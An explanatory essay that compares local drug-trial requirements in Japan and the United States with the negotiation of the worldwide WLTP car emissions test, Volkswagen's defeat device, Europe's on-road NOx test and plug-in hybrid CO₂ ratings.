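But such drugs are rare. Hirano and colleagues looked at 74 drugs that nine companies launched in Japan between 2009 and 2019. For 69 of them, the company and the regulator saw little or no ethnic difference that mattered to patients. The other five had different blood levels, but only two, eltrombopag and the hepatitis C drug simeprevir, showed a significant difference in safety in phase I. For ticagrelor, which prevents blood clots, exposure was 1.4 times as high in Asian subjects, but Japan approved the same dose as other countries.

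These numbers probably understate the risk a little. The 69 drugs include some with too little data to judge and exclude any that a company abandoned after a bad result in Japanese volunteers. The researchers also work for companies that would like to skip the trials. But even if the true number of drugs with a safety difference were three times as high, more than nine in ten would show none.

### The cost of waiting

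Of 149 drugs that the United States approved between 1992 and 1996, 51 per cent were still unavailable in Japan in 2000, according to an industry figure that Kuo quotes. Local trials cannot account for all of this, since companies may also stay away because of prices or slow reviews. But a bridging study usually started after the foreign trials had finished, which added a delay. *From the difference to the similarity*, which Nakajima wrote for the Japanese manufacturers' association, concluded that bridging could not solve the "drug lag" and that Japan had to join global trials early.

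In 2007 Japan's health ministry issued guidance to encourage Japanese participation in multi-regional trials, in which patients in several countries take part under the same protocol. Regulators can then compare Japanese results with the rest while the trial is running. But the ministry still generally expected a separate phase I study in Japanese subjects first. By the time a foreign company had finished that study, the global trial might have closed to new patients.

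Delaying a drug's approval occasionally protects patients. When Merck found in 2004 that its arthritis drug Vioxx was harming long-term users, the drug was still in local trials in Japan and had not been approved there. The delay spared Japanese patients, but the local trials had not discovered the problem.

### Japan reverses the presumption

On 25 December 2023, Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare changed its rule on phase I studies. Under its *Basic principles for conducting phase 1 studies in Japanese* (2023), a company that has done its early trials abroad does not, in principle, need an additional phase I study in Japanese subjects before Japan joins a multi-regional trial. The company must still show that the risk to Japanese participants is acceptable and manageable. The ministry said it was concerned that small foreign biotechnology companies would otherwise leave Japan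 out.

Japan thus moved much closer to the position Europe had taken 30 years earlier, but it kept exceptions. A separate study is still more likely for a drug that often causes serious side effects and has a narrow gap between the useful and the harmful dose, as many cancer drugs do. A company should also consider one if Japan has many patients and there is enough time.

Some Japanese specialists think this goes too far. In *The Necessity of Japanese Clinical Phase 1 Trials*, Fukase (2025) calls phase I a "safety valve" and cites many drugs that behaved differently in Japanese people. Eltrombopag supports this argument, because a small study revealed the difference before large numbers of patients took the drug. A phase I trial is much less useful for detecting rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one person in 100, there is a 79 per cent chance that none of the 24 volunteers in a trial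 will be seriously injured. According to E5, about 300 patients are needed to assess such a risk.

Japanese regulators reported on the new policy at a symposium in August 2025. The slides, which open with JPMA / PhRMA / EFPIA's *Survey Results on the Notification of Conducting Phase I Study in Japanese* (2025), include data from the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), which reviews drugs in Japan. Over eight successive periods, Japanese phase I studies fell from 47.1 to 22.4 per cent of the first trials that companies registered for a new drug. Most of the decline was gradual, and the agency attributes the longer trend to growing experience since 2007. So the 2023 decision partly confirmed what reviewers were already doing.

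The industry associations surveyed 64 companies in autumn 2024. Eleven had asked the PMDA to let Japan join a global trial without a prior Japanese phase I study, for a total of 17 projects. The agency agreed in 13 cases, although in two of them it wanted a Japanese phase I study to run in parallel. Foreign companies owned 15 of the 17 projects, which suggests that the old rule had mainly affected them. The associations could not work out what distinguished the accepted projects from the rejected ones, so companies still cannot predict the agency's decision even though the presumption has changed.

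Regulators still look at the results for Japanese patients separately after a global trial. *Impact of Japanese Subpopulation Data and Overall Survival in Pivotal Trials* examines 165 cancer drug approvals in Japan. In 13 of them (7.9 per cent), the drug appeared to do worse than the comparison treatment among Japanese patients, although it had done better in the trial as a whole.

Chance alone could produce a result like this. Suppose a drug reduces the death rate by 30 per cent in every population, and 60 of the Japanese patients in a trial die. The Japanese results would still make the drug look harmful about 8 per cent of the time. Some of the 13 drugs may work less well in Japanese patients, but the total is not evidence that they do.

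### The United States and a Chinese cancer drug

A Japanese statistician who had worked at the FDA once told Kuo that the Americans, in Japan's position, would also ask for more trials in American subjects. The FDA made such a request in 2022.

Eli Lilly, an American company, had applied to sell sintilimab, a lung cancer drug from its Chinese partner Innovent. The main trial had taken place entirely in China. In February the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies should do further trials before approval, and in March the agency rejected the application.

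The FDA objected that patients in a single country might not reflect the diversity of American patients or their medical care. It also objected to the trial's design. The trial compared sintilimab plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone, but American doctors were already adding a similar drug, pembrolizumab, which had been shown to prolong life. The trial also mainly measured how long the cancer took to grow, while the FDA wanted evidence on survival.

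The objection to the comparison did not depend on where the trial took place. E5 does not cover that objection because, according to the official answers, the guideline applies only once foreign data meet the new region's own requirements. The objection about the population was weaker, since the FDA had not identified a biological reason to expect sintilimab to act differently in Americans. It had put the burden of proof on those relying on foreign data, as Japan used to.

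Lilly had planned to undercut the price of existing drugs, so the American makers of those drugs benefited from the refusal. But the FDA did accept some data from China. In October 2023 it approved toripalimab, a drug of the same class, for a rare cancer of the upper throat, based largely on trials in China and neighbouring countries. The United States had no approved alternative for that cancer, so choosing the right comparison was less of a problem.

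US policy then became more openly about rivalry. In September 2025 the New York Times reported on a draft executive order that would subject companies relying on Chinese trial data to tougher FDA review and higher fees. The White House said it was not actively considering the draft. Such a rule would apply because the data were Chinese, regardless of the drug or the quality of the trial.

### Telling concern from protection

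Regulators rarely have conclusive evidence about a new drug in their own population. In DIA Global Forum's *Ethnic Differences, Regulatory Policies, and COVID-19*, a specialist observes that when the science is uncertain, an authority's general policy matters more to the decision. That leaves room for protectionism, but it also means that a regulator can demand local data in good faith without proof that its population responds differently.

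The evidence a regulator would accept helps show why it requires local trials. If the worry is biological, the volunteers' ancestry should matter more than the clinic's location. Hirano and colleagues found that companies could run their phase I studies in Japanese subjects inside or outside Japan, which fits a worry about biology and would do little to keep business in Japanese hospitals. Taiwan's acceptance of data from elsewhere in Asia also fits a biological worry. If the worry is about medical practice, as it partly was with sintilimab, a trial using the local standard treatment should be enough.

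If the safety concern is real, the data a regulator requests should also vary with the drug. A regulator worried about metabolism has good reason to ask for more data on eltrombopag than on an eye drop that barely enters the blood. Japan's practice around 2000 looks poor here, because the ministry often wanted a comparative study whatever the drug's properties. Its later record is better, because it relaxed the requirement as evidence accumulated, though slowly.

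Japan's demand for local trials seems to have reflected a genuine safety concern but imposed far too heavy a burden of proof. It acted as a trade barrier because foreign companies had the most trials to repeat, and Japanese hospitals and physicians had reasons to like it. But there is no record of Japanese drug companies asking for the rule, and some of them were hurt by it. The American draft order of 2025 is easier to judge, because a company could not have satisfied it by showing that its drug worked equally well in Chinese and American patients.

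## Who got what in the worldwide car emissions test?

Carmakers had much the same problem as drug companies, because a model sold in Europe, Japan and the United States had to go through a different emissions test for each market. In March 2014 the UN forum WP.29 adopted a common procedure, the WLTP. Several parties got a detail that suited them, often as an option that the others could ignore. As a result, the same car can still have different official fuel consumption figures in Europe and Japan.

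### A car on rollers

In a laboratory emissions test, the car stands still while its driven wheels turn a set of rollers. The driver follows a speed trace, which gives the required speed for every second of the test. The rollers resist the wheels with the force that air, tyres and the car's mass would produce on a road. Instruments dilute and sample the exhaust, and the laboratory divides the grams of each gas by the kilometres driven.

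Laboratory results are reproducible because technicians can control the temperature and the speed, according to a paper from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2014). But those results may not match emissions on the road, a problem the diesel scandal made notorious.

The choice of trace affects which cars do well. Air resistance matters much more on a motorway than in town, so a faster trace favours sleek cars over boxy ones.

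### Why each region had its own test

Europe used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a stylized speed pattern with gentle accelerations. Parts of it date back to directives from 1970 and 1991, according to Schmidt's (2019) report for Germany's environment agency, *Entwicklung einer neuen, harmonisierten Testprozedur im Rahmen der Fahrzyklusentwicklung (WLTP) für Pkw*. Japan used a slower cycle called JC08. For fuel economy, the United States combined a city cycle and a highway cycle, weighted 55 and 45 per cent.

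These differences probably did not begin as protectionism. Yang and Bandivadekar's study for New Zealand's transport ministry, *Methods of converting the type-approval fuel economy and CO2 emission values*, explains that most regions wrote their tests before the car industry became global. Each regulator had a captive local market and little reason to coordinate with the others. The differences became expensive once carmakers wanted to sell the same models everywhere.

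Japan, the EU and the United States jointly proposed a common test in December 2009, according to *Proposal to develop a new global technical regulation on worldwide harmonized light* (2009), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues UN working papers.

### Building an average drive

Engineers built the new speed trace, the WLTC, from recordings of more than 760,000 km of real driving in 14 countries (Haniu, Matsuoka and Ito, 2022, *Overview of the Development of WLTC and Application for the Random Cycle*). They cut the recordings into "short trips", each running from one stop to the next.

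Japan had proposed sorting the data by road type (urban, rural and motorway). But speed limits and driving styles on each type of road differed too much between regions, so the engineers sorted short trips by top speed instead. They then weighted each region's data by its traffic:

| Phase | Top speed of short trip | EU and Switzerland | United States | India | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
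| Low | Up to 60 km/h | 33% | 23% | 22% | 16% | 6% |
| Medium | 60–80 km/h | 24% | 44% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| High | 80–110 km/h | 29% | 55% | 10% | 2% | 4% |
| Extra-high | Over 110 km/h | 43% | 55% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

The calculation behind the weighting started from vehicle-hours, the total time vehicles spend on the road, according to *Europe-centric light duty test cycle and differences with respect to the WLTP* (Marotta and Tutuianu, 2012), a report from the European Commission's research centre. An hour in a traffic jam therefore counted as much as an hour on a motorway, which gave slow driving more influence than a count of kilometres would have. The United Nations' *Global technical regulation No. 15* (2014), the legal text of the WLTP, nevertheless describes the weighting as being by mileage.

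The engineers set the total length at 1,800 seconds, as in the existing UN cycles for trucks and motorcycles, and divided it among the phases in proportion to traffic. They calculated the number of short trips in each phase with this formula:

number of short trips = (phase length − average stop) ÷ (average short trip + average stop)

Suppose a phase lasts 600 seconds, the average stop 30 seconds and the average short trip 84 seconds. The formula gives (600 − 30) ÷ (84 + 30), or five short trips. The phase starts and ends with the car standing still, so it has six stops.

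Many combinations of real short trips of suitable lengths could fill these slots. After a first screening, a computer compared roughly 10 to 100 million of them with the weighted world data and picked the one whose mix of speeds and accelerations was closest.

The selection was automatic, but engineers then edited the result. Japan presented the first version, and laboratories in several countries tested it. The group made the accelerations stronger, which were milder than in the data, and limited braking so that tyres would not lock on the rollers. It also cut the opening idle from 28 seconds to 11, close to the median in the data.

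### Whose traffic counted?

The weights given to each region's driving were negotiable. GlobalAutoRegs' *Development of World-wide Light-duty Test Cycle* (2011) reproduces the minutes of a June 2011 meeting where Asian delegations complained that old traffic statistics missed recent growth in some countries. European delegations worried that one weighting option would badly under-represent European driving. Nobody objected when India presented traffic figures from 2010, which raised its weights by three to six percentage points and slightly lowered those of Japan, the EU and the United States.

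This is unusually good evidence of national influence on a technical detail, because the minutes record the request, the reason and the change. The reason was sound, since Indian traffic was growing fast. Marotta and Tutuianu describe the adjustment a little differently, as a 50 per cent increase in India's traffic figure to allow for predicted growth. If they are right, the test is partly based on forecast traffic.

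India's driving data were more limited than its weights suggest. They came from 18 vehicles in and around six cities. The drivers' employers paid for the fuel, so the drivers had less reason to drive economically. India asked why the group had not chosen other speed thresholds, such as 40, 60 and 90 km/h. The minutes do not record why India asked, and the group agreed to add an earlier analysis to the file.

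China's weight was zero. Its delegation told the same meeting that it did not yet have its government's permission to submit driving data. The minutes do not record why. The chairman decided to go ahead without China because of the timetable.

The EU benefited from the averaging. Marotta and Tutuianu found that the weighted world data closely resembled European driving, because European drivers accelerate less sharply than Americans but more sharply than drivers in the Asian data. They called this a "fortuitous coincidence". Because of the resemblance, the EU dropped the idea of a separate European cycle. But the resemblance depended on the weights, which European delegations had argued about.

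### Japan and the fourth phase

The original plan for the test had a single high-speed phase. According to Marotta and Tutuianu, motorway speed limits were around 130 km/h in Europe and the United States but around 100 km/h in India, Japan and South Korea. They call splitting it into high and extra-high phases "the only possible compromise" that preserved a harmonized approach. The UN text then allowed any country to leave out the extra-high phase.

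Japan leaves out the extra-high-speed part of the test. Haniu and Yano (2022), in *Electric Range and Electric Energy Consumption Test for Electric Vehicles under WLTP*, say this is to match domestic driving. The weights support this explanation, since Japan accounted for only 1 per cent of extra-high-speed traffic. Japan may also have had a commercial motive. Hybrid cars, a Japanese speciality, save most fuel in stop-and-go traffic, so a test without fast motorway driving suits them. But neither account mentions a Japanese carmaker asking for the omission.

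An official figure is the total emissions divided by the total distance, so leaving out a phase changes it. Marotta and Tutuianu published simulated CO₂ emissions for ten typical diesel and ten typical petrol cars with warm engines on a draft of the cycle. The table combines those emissions with the phase distances from the final version.

| Test | Distance | Time | Average speed | Average diesel | Average petrol |
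|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three phases (Japan) | 15.01 km | 1,477 s | 36.6 km/h | 141 g/km | 182 g/km |
| All four phases (EU) | 23.27 km | 1,800 s | 46.5 km/h | 143 g/km | 179 g/km |

The average diesel emits about 2,115 g over the 15.01 km of the first three phases, or 141 g/km. The extra-high phase adds 1,216 g over another 8.25 km, which raises the average to 143 g/km. That phase takes up 18 per cent of the test's time but covers 35 per cent of its distance, so it accounts for more than a third of the result.

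The petrol cars, by contrast, look slightly worse in the Japanese version. A buyer who compared a Japanese figure for one car with a European figure for another could therefore pick the wrong car if the two figures were close.

But a laboratory records emissions phase by phase, so it can work out the Japanese figure from a European run without testing the car again. The option is therefore much cheaper for foreign companies than Japan's old demand for local drug trials. Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) says in its briefing *乗用車等の国際調和排出ガス・燃費試験法(WLTP)* that Japan led the talks and that a single test can now supply the data for approval in several countries.

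### Cars too weak for the trace

The main trace reaches 131 km/h, which some small vans and cars cannot manage. The UN text therefore sorts vehicles by engine power per kilogram of unladen mass:

- Class 1 vehicles have up to 22 watts per kilogram.
- Class 2 vehicles have more than 22 and up to 34 watts per kilogram.
- Class 3 vehicles have more than 34 watts per kilogram and follow the main trace, or a slightly gentler version if they cannot reach 120 km/h.

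A 900 kg van with an 18-kilowatt engine has 20 watts per kilogram, so it belongs in Class 1 and never has to go faster than about 64 km/h during the test.

*International*, an entry on the reference site TransportPolicy, says Class 1 represents vehicles driven in India, and Class 2 represents vehicles driven in India and low-powered vehicles in Japan and Europe. India clearly benefits from these classes, but it may not have asked for them. Haniu and colleagues report that someone pointed out the problem at a drafting meeting, but they don't name the delegation. Their examples are commercial vans and the tiny goods vehicles common in Japan.

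At first Japan tested every car on the Class 3 trace, because it had no Class 1 vehicles and very few in Class 2. Since October 2021 it has allowed small electric cars with limited power to use the gentler cycles for the lower classes.

### How warm is the laboratory?

Europe's old test allowed any temperature from 20 to 30 °C. An early WLTP draft set it at 25 ± 2 °C. Marotta and Tutuianu report that the EU accepted this for the sake of harmonization, although it considered 15–18 °C more realistic for Europe. They do not say who proposed 25 °C or why.

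The final procedure sets the test temperature at 23 °C but lets each party correct the CO₂ result to a temperature typical of its own region. The EU chose 14 °C. A laboratory tests one representative car at both temperatures and applies the ratio of the two results to similar models. If that car emits 120 g/km at 23 °C and 122.4 g/km at 14 °C, the laboratory raises every result in the group by 2 per cent.

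The ICCT estimated the effect of the colder test at about 2 g/km. Like the hotter test room requested in the heater example, the colder test reflected a local condition, but it made the home industry's results worse, so the EU's stated reason is easy to believe. While the correction was still under discussion, a policy update (ICCT 2013) predicted that the other parties might not agree to it and that it would become a regional option.

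Despite the effort that went into the trace, Marotta and Tutuianu expected changes to test conditions like these, such as testing the heaviest version of a model instead of the lightest, to raise CO₂ figures more than the new trace would. In the 2012 simulations, switching from the NEDC to the new trace alone raised the average diesel's CO₂ by only 1.9 per cent and lowered the average petrol car's by 2.2 per cent. The WLTC has sharper accelerations, but the car also spends less of the test idling and covers more than twice the distance.

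### Europe's deadline

European law called for a review of the CO₂ test by 2014. The UN text describes this as a "major political driving factor" in the timetable for the first phase of work, so the EU clearly influenced the schedule.

The schedule in turn affected the test's content. Because of it, the drafters went ahead without Chinese data in 2011 and left several questions about electric and hybrid cars for a later amendment. The EU did not write the WLTP into law until 2017, so in hindsight there was time to wait a little longer for China's data, though China might not have sent it.

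### The United States steps back

The United States began as a co-sponsor but, according to the ICCT's 2013 update, "removed itself" from the process early and then only monitored it. *Development of the World-wide harmonized Light duty Test Cycle (WLTC)* lists the EU, Switzerland and Japan as sponsors and the United States as a contributor.

China, the EU, India, Japan and South Korea were among those who voted for the regulation in March 2014, while the United States and Canada abstained. The American delegate said that existing national rules provided significant controls and that his government had to check whether the new test was equivalent. He added that the United States supported the regulation and hoped to bring the two sets of rules closer together, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation on Worldwide harmonized Light* (2013). In 2021 Yang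 and Bandivadekar still listed the city and highway cycles as the American test.

The delegate's statement explains the abstention, but these accounts give no motive for the earlier withdrawal. American driving stayed in the data, with 55 per cent of the weight in both the high and extra-high phases. Without it, Europe would have had about 96 per cent of the weight in the extra-high phase. European cars now have to pass a test whose motorway phase is based largely on American driving, although the American government does not use the test.

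### China's own cycle and India's draft

China adopted the WLTC for its limits on pollutants, but it also developed its own cycle, the China Light-duty Vehicle Test Cycle (CLTC), from Chinese driving data. It published the CLTC in 2019 and applied it first to the energy consumption and range of electric cars, while petrol cars moved to the WLTC. The CLTC for passenger cars covers 14.48 km in 1,800 seconds.

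| Cycle | Average speed |
|---|---|
| JC08 (Japan's previous test) | 24 km/h |
| CLTC (China) | 29 km/h |
| NEDC (Europe's previous test) | 33 km/h |
| WLTC, three phases (Japan) | 37 km/h |
| WLTC, four phases (EU) | 47 km/h |

China's official reason for using its own test cycle was that foreign cycles did not reflect Chinese traffic. That is plausible, since the WLTC includes no Chinese driving data. A slow cycle also gives electric cars a longer official range, which helps an industry that the Chinese government promotes. But foreign makers who sell electric cars in China get the same advantage, so this is weak evidence of protectionism.

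India is moving towards the common test. In December 2025 it published a draft standard, the Automotive Industry Standards Committee's *Test Method, Testing Equipment and Related Procedures for Type Approval* (2025), and invited comments until 14 January 2026. The draft is based on the UN regulation. Its list of abbreviations includes the low, medium and high phases but not the extra-high phase, in which Indian traffic had no weight. The omission suggests that India will leave that phase out, as Japan does.

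### Is the test still worldwide?

The EU and Japan have since written their differences into a UN regulation. In 2020 they jointly submitted proposals for the new vehicle regulation, and the working papers listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 154* include separate provisions for three and four phases. According to EU legislation, the regulation has two regional levels, and only Level 1A uses the EU's four phases. The original UN text sets no emission limits because its drafters expected governments to want different ones.

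New Zealand's experience shows how much the parties still gained. It imports all its cars, and by 2021 it was receiving vehicles certified on six different cycles. Yang and Bandivadekar explain that converting a result from one cycle to another is imprecise, because the energy a car needs depends on its mass and shape as well as on the speed trace. The exception is converting a four-phase WLTC result to a three-phase one, which is exact if the manufacturer supplies the results for each phase. Japan and the EU publish different numbers, but anyone with the phase data can compare them.

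The options did less to make the test representative of each country's traffic. A country can drop a phase but cannot change the others, and Japan's data carried only 16 per cent of the weight even in the low phase. Japan's new three-phase test is on average 50 per cent faster than JC08, so if JC08 represented Japanese traffic fairly, the new test does so less well. A country whose traffic differs more from the average, or was never in the data, may well get a more representative test from its own cycle, which is what China chose to use for electric cars.

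On balance, the regional options were worthwhile because they let countries drop the parts of the test that suited them worst, with very little loss of comparability. Comparability suffered more when the United States kept its old cycles and China wrote a new one, because no calculation can convert those results exactly into WLTP figures.

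## Did the emissions tests measure what cars emit on the road?

Under Europe's old laboratory test, the NEDC, the gap between official and real fuel consumption grew for 15 years. Many diesel cars also emitted several times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs and help to form smog. Its replacement, the WLTP, brought the fuel figures for ordinary cars closer to reality, and a separate on-road test now covers NOx. The official figures for plug-in hybrids are still far too low, mainly because of one assumption.

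### From 4 to 37 per cent

The ICCT report *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) compares cars' official CO₂ figures with their emissions on the road, using mileage and fuel data that drivers logged on the German website Spritmonitor.de. A litre of petrol always releases about the same amount of CO₂, so each litre per 100 km corresponds to 22.78 g/km. If a car has an official figure of 120 g/km and its owner logs 7 litres per 100 km, it emits 159 g/km on the road, which is 33 per cent more. The average gap was 4 per cent for cars registered in 2001 and about 37 per cent for those registered in 2016.

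ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2016) put the gap higher, at 9 per cent in 2001 and 42 per cent in 2015. It combined several sources, while Spritmonitor mostly covers private cars and probably understates the gap for the whole fleet. The gap grew in both series. By 2016 it had cancelled about two-thirds of the efficiency gains carmakers had achieved in official tests since 2001, according to Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy ‘gap’ stabilising*.

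Since 2021 every new combustion or hybrid car in the EU has had to carry a meter that records its lifetime fuel use and mileage. Díaz and colleagues analysed readings from about 8 million cars registered from 2021 to 2023, the latest data available. The average gap under the WLTP, excluding plug-in hybrids, rose from 18 to 19 per cent over those years. The 2023 figure is less certain because the readings cover only 13 per cent of that year's cars.

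This 19 per cent is not comparable with the old 37 per cent, because the two figures come from different kinds of data. On Spritmonitor, the WLTP gap is 11–12 per cent, so the new test removed about two-thirds of the old gap.

The WLTP narrowed the gap mainly by raising the official figures. The ICCT (2024) multiplies NEDC figures by 1.21 to convert them to WLTP figures. A car that emits 137 g/km on the road and scored 100 g/km under the NEDC would therefore score about 121 g/km under the WLTP, which leaves a gap of 13 per cent. The car would still burn just as much fuel. Díaz and colleagues estimate that the real emissions of new cars with combustion engines fell by only 1 per cent between 2018 and 2023, while their official emissions fell by 16 per cent.

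### Why the gap grew while the test stayed the same

Part of the gap came from a test that was unlike real driving. Gardner Business Media's *Gap Grows Between European Test and Real-World Fuel Economy* lists gentle acceleration, low test weights and a "cold start" at 85 °F (29 °C). Engines burn more fuel when they are cold, so cars use less fuel in a warm laboratory than they would on a winter morning.

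But an unrepresentative test alone should produce a fairly steady gap. The NEDC hardly changed between 2001 and 2016, while the gap grew ninefold. Wider use of air conditioning, which stayed off during the test, may explain some of the growth. Carmakers' optimization for the test probably explains more. In 2009 the EU adopted CO₂ standards for carmakers, based on laboratory results, and by 2015 the gap had more than doubled.

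Much of this optimizing was lawful, such as fitting start-stop systems, which switch off the engine when the car is standing still. Cars idled for about 24 per cent of the NEDC's 1,180 seconds but idle for only about 13 per cent of the more realistic WLTC. An engine that burns 0.6 litres an hour at idle would use 0.42 litres per 100 km on idling in the NEDC and 0.17 in the WLTC. Start-stop saves fuel on the road, but its benefit looked about two and a half times as large in the NEDC as it does in the WLTC.

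Other methods lowered the test result without saving the customer any fuel, because they did not change the car on sale. Before the test, a laboratory could pump up the tyres or charge the battery fully so that the engine spent less energy recharging it.

The ICCT (2017) compared more than 1.5 million cars in the EU, the United States, China and Japan, and found that the gap between test and on-road emissions had grown in all four, fastest in the EU.

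A carmaker can also cheat with a defeat device, usually software that weakens the emission controls outside the test. American and EU law ban these devices, although EU law allows exceptions, for example to protect the engine.

### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

In 2013 engineers from West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. They published the results in May 2014. Two of the cars were Volkswagens that had passed in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the American NOx limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

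California's regulator followed up with its own tests, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to using a defeat device, software that detected the pattern of a laboratory test and ran the full emission controls only then. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. More laboratory tests on the standard cycle would not have exposed it, because the cars were designed to pass them. The on-road trips revealed the excess emissions because the software did not detect that the cars were being tested.

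Volkswagen then had to update the software, and the update led to a new dispute. Carmakers argued that they could lawfully reduce exhaust treatment in cool weather to protect the engine. In a case about Volkswagen's update, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in November 2022 that environmental groups may challenge the approval of cars with possible defeat devices, according to Agence Europe's *Dieselgate, CJEU confirms that an approved environmental association is entitled to challenge*.

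### How far above the limit?

The EU was already preparing an on-road test, called Real Driving Emissions (RDE), when the scandal broke. In this test, a technician attaches portable instruments to the car and drives it on public roads with varying acceleration, as ERTICO's *New real driving emissions tests for cars compulsory from September 2017* explains. The laboratory limit for NOx from diesel cars was 80 mg/km. Governments had to agree on a "conformity factor", the multiple of that limit that a car could emit on the road.

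edie reports what the European Commission first proposed and what national representatives agreed on 28 October 2015, about a month after Volkswagen's admission:

| Stage | Commission's first proposal | Agreed factor |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.6 × 80 = 128 mg/km | 2.1 × 80 = 168 mg/km |
| Second | 1.2 × 80 = 96 mg/km | 1.5 × 80 = 120 mg/km |

The first stage applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars from September 2019. The second applied to new models from January 2020 and to all new cars from January 2021. According to edie, carmakers and countries including Britain, France, Germany and Spain lobbied heavily before the agreement, and only the Netherlands opposed it.

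The carmakers' association, ACEA, had said in *Real Driving Emissions (RDE)* (2015) that it supported fast adoption of the test but had "significant and new concerns" about the Commission's proposal. The industry objected on record and had a clear commercial interest, and the final text was looser. This is good evidence that national industries influenced the numbers. The evidence about individual governments is weaker because it comes largely from unnamed EU sources.

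The Commission defended the result as a large improvement. CLEPA's *European Commission on RDE agreement* (2015), which reproduces the Commission's press release, says that on-road emissions exceeded the laboratory limit by 400 per cent on average. That is five times the limit, or 400 mg/km, so even the first stage required average diesel emissions to fall by more than half.

### Was the margin only measurement error?

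Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, so a car that emits 80 mg/km might sometimes produce a higher reading. The Commission said that the factor of 1.5 accounted for this margin of error. If 40 mg/km was enough to cover measurement error, the other 48 mg/km allowed by the first stage's factor of 2.1 must have had another purpose. Wired-Gov's *Parliament decides not to veto car emissions test update* attributes the extra allowance to "technical limits" to improving the diesel cars then in production.

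The allowance for error also worked entirely in the carmakers' favour. If an instrument reads 25 per cent too low, a car that emits 160 mg/km is measured at 120 and passes the second stage. A generous margin prevents laboratories from failing cars that meet the limit, but it also lets more cars that exceed it pass.

A motion in the European Parliament to veto the factors failed in February 2016 by 323 votes to 317, with 61 abstentions.

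The cities of Paris, Brussels and Madrid then sued, arguing that the Commission had no right to set on-road values above the legal limit. In 2018 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, agreed and annulled part of the regulation. Agence Europe's *Dieselgate, Member States want to maintain control of conformity factor* reports that in December 2019 member states backed a value of 1.43 times the legal limit, or 114 mg/km, and insisted that the decision should remain political.

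The Court of Justice overturned the 2018 judgment on 13 January 2022. It held that the regulation did not directly concern the cities, so they had no standing to challenge it (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court*, 2022). The court's own adviser had sided with the cities, Courthouse News reported. The court did not decide whether the margin was justified. It also held that the cities could still restrict traffic by cars that met the on-road test, according to Van Bael & Bellis, the law firm that represented ACEA.

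The EU cut the factor to 1.1, or 88 mg/km, for new models from September 2023. This left a margin for error less than a quarter of the one allowed in 2015. Instruments and procedures had improved in the meantime, but the size of the cut suggests that the original margin was generous.

### What the national authorities missed

EU countries must accept each other's type approvals. After the Volkswagen scandal broke, the European Parliament pointed out that neither the Commission nor another country's authority could reassess an approval or order a recall. So if one authority overlooked a defeat device, the others could do little about it.

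Parliament also set up a committee of inquiry, which reported in 2017. It concluded that member states had failed in their legal duty to monitor and enforce the ban on defeat devices, and that none of them had found Volkswagen's. Their authorities had relied on laboratory tests, although the Commission's research centre had measured high NOx emissions on the road years earlier. The committee criticized the Commission for failing to act on these measurements.

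National interest may explain some of the inaction, because an authority that exposed a domestic carmaker would have hurt an important employer. But authorities in countries without large carmakers did not find the device either. The authorities' weak powers and their habit of trusting the laboratory test probably mattered too.

### The cost in lives

Susan Anenberg and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2017 that diesel vehicles' NOx emissions above the certified limits caused about 38,000 premature deaths in 2015. They studied 11 large markets and included trucks and buses. Jan Eiof Jonson and colleagues, in a European study from the same year, attributed almost 10,000 premature deaths a year to NOx from diesel cars and vans, about half of them to emissions above the limits.

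These numbers come from models of how pollution spreads and how it affects death rates, so they could be far off. But the harm from NOx is much better established than any harm from a phone that slightly exceeds its radiation limit, and the excess NOx from cars that wrongly passed the test probably killed people.

The on-road test seems to have helped. Roadside sensors that measure the exhaust of passing cars in European cities have found much lower NOx from diesels approved under RDE than from earlier models. Some of the improvement may be due to the scandal and the scrutiny that followed. But unlike the earlier limits, the test gave carmakers a strong reason to fit better exhaust treatment and keep it working outside the laboratory. City air improves more slowly than new cars do because older diesels remain on the road.

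### One assumption about plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that its owner can charge from the grid, as well as a combustion engine. The laboratory measures its emissions first while it drains the battery and again once the battery is empty. To combine the two, regulators need a "utility factor", the share of driving that people do in battery mode:

official CO₂ = share × battery-mode emissions + (1 − share) × empty-battery emissions

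Plötz, Gnann and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory adjustments for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe*, give the EU's formula for that share:

share = 1 − exp[−Σ cᵢ (x/d)ⁱ], summed from i = 1 to 10

Here x is the car's range in battery mode in kilometres, the ten values of c are fixed constants, and d is a scaling distance. A larger d lowers the assumed share. The EU used 800 km until 2024 and then moved to 2,200 km, starting with new models in 2025. It planned to raise d again to 4,260 km. At 2,200 km, a car with a range of 80 km gets the same assumed share as a car with a range of 29 km did at 800 km.

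The next table applies the formula to an invented car with an electric range of 80 km. In the laboratory it emits 8 g/km in battery mode and 160 g/km once the battery is empty. The last two rows use averages from *Smoke screen*, an analysis by the campaign group Transport & Environment of on-board data from more than 800,000 plug-in hybrids.

| Assumption | Share in battery mode | Combined CO₂ |
|---|---|---|
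| Formula until 2024 | 86% | 29 g/km |
| Formula from 2025 | 59% | 71 g/km |
| Planned revision | 38% | 102 g/km |
| Measured share, laboratory emissions | 41% | 98 g/km |
| Measured share, and 68 g/km measured in battery mode | 41% | 122 g/km |

The planned revision would more than triple the original rating for the same car. Replacing the old assumed share with the measured one accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between 29 and 122 g/km. The rest arises because the engine often runs in battery mode too, for example when the driver accelerates hard.

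Transport & Environment compares the 84 per cent that regulators assumed on average with the 27 per cent of distance that cars drove on electricity alone. This comparison slightly exaggerates the error, because the regulators' figure covers all driving in battery mode, including stretches where the engine runs. The comparable real-world figure is 41 per cent, still less than half of what regulators assumed.

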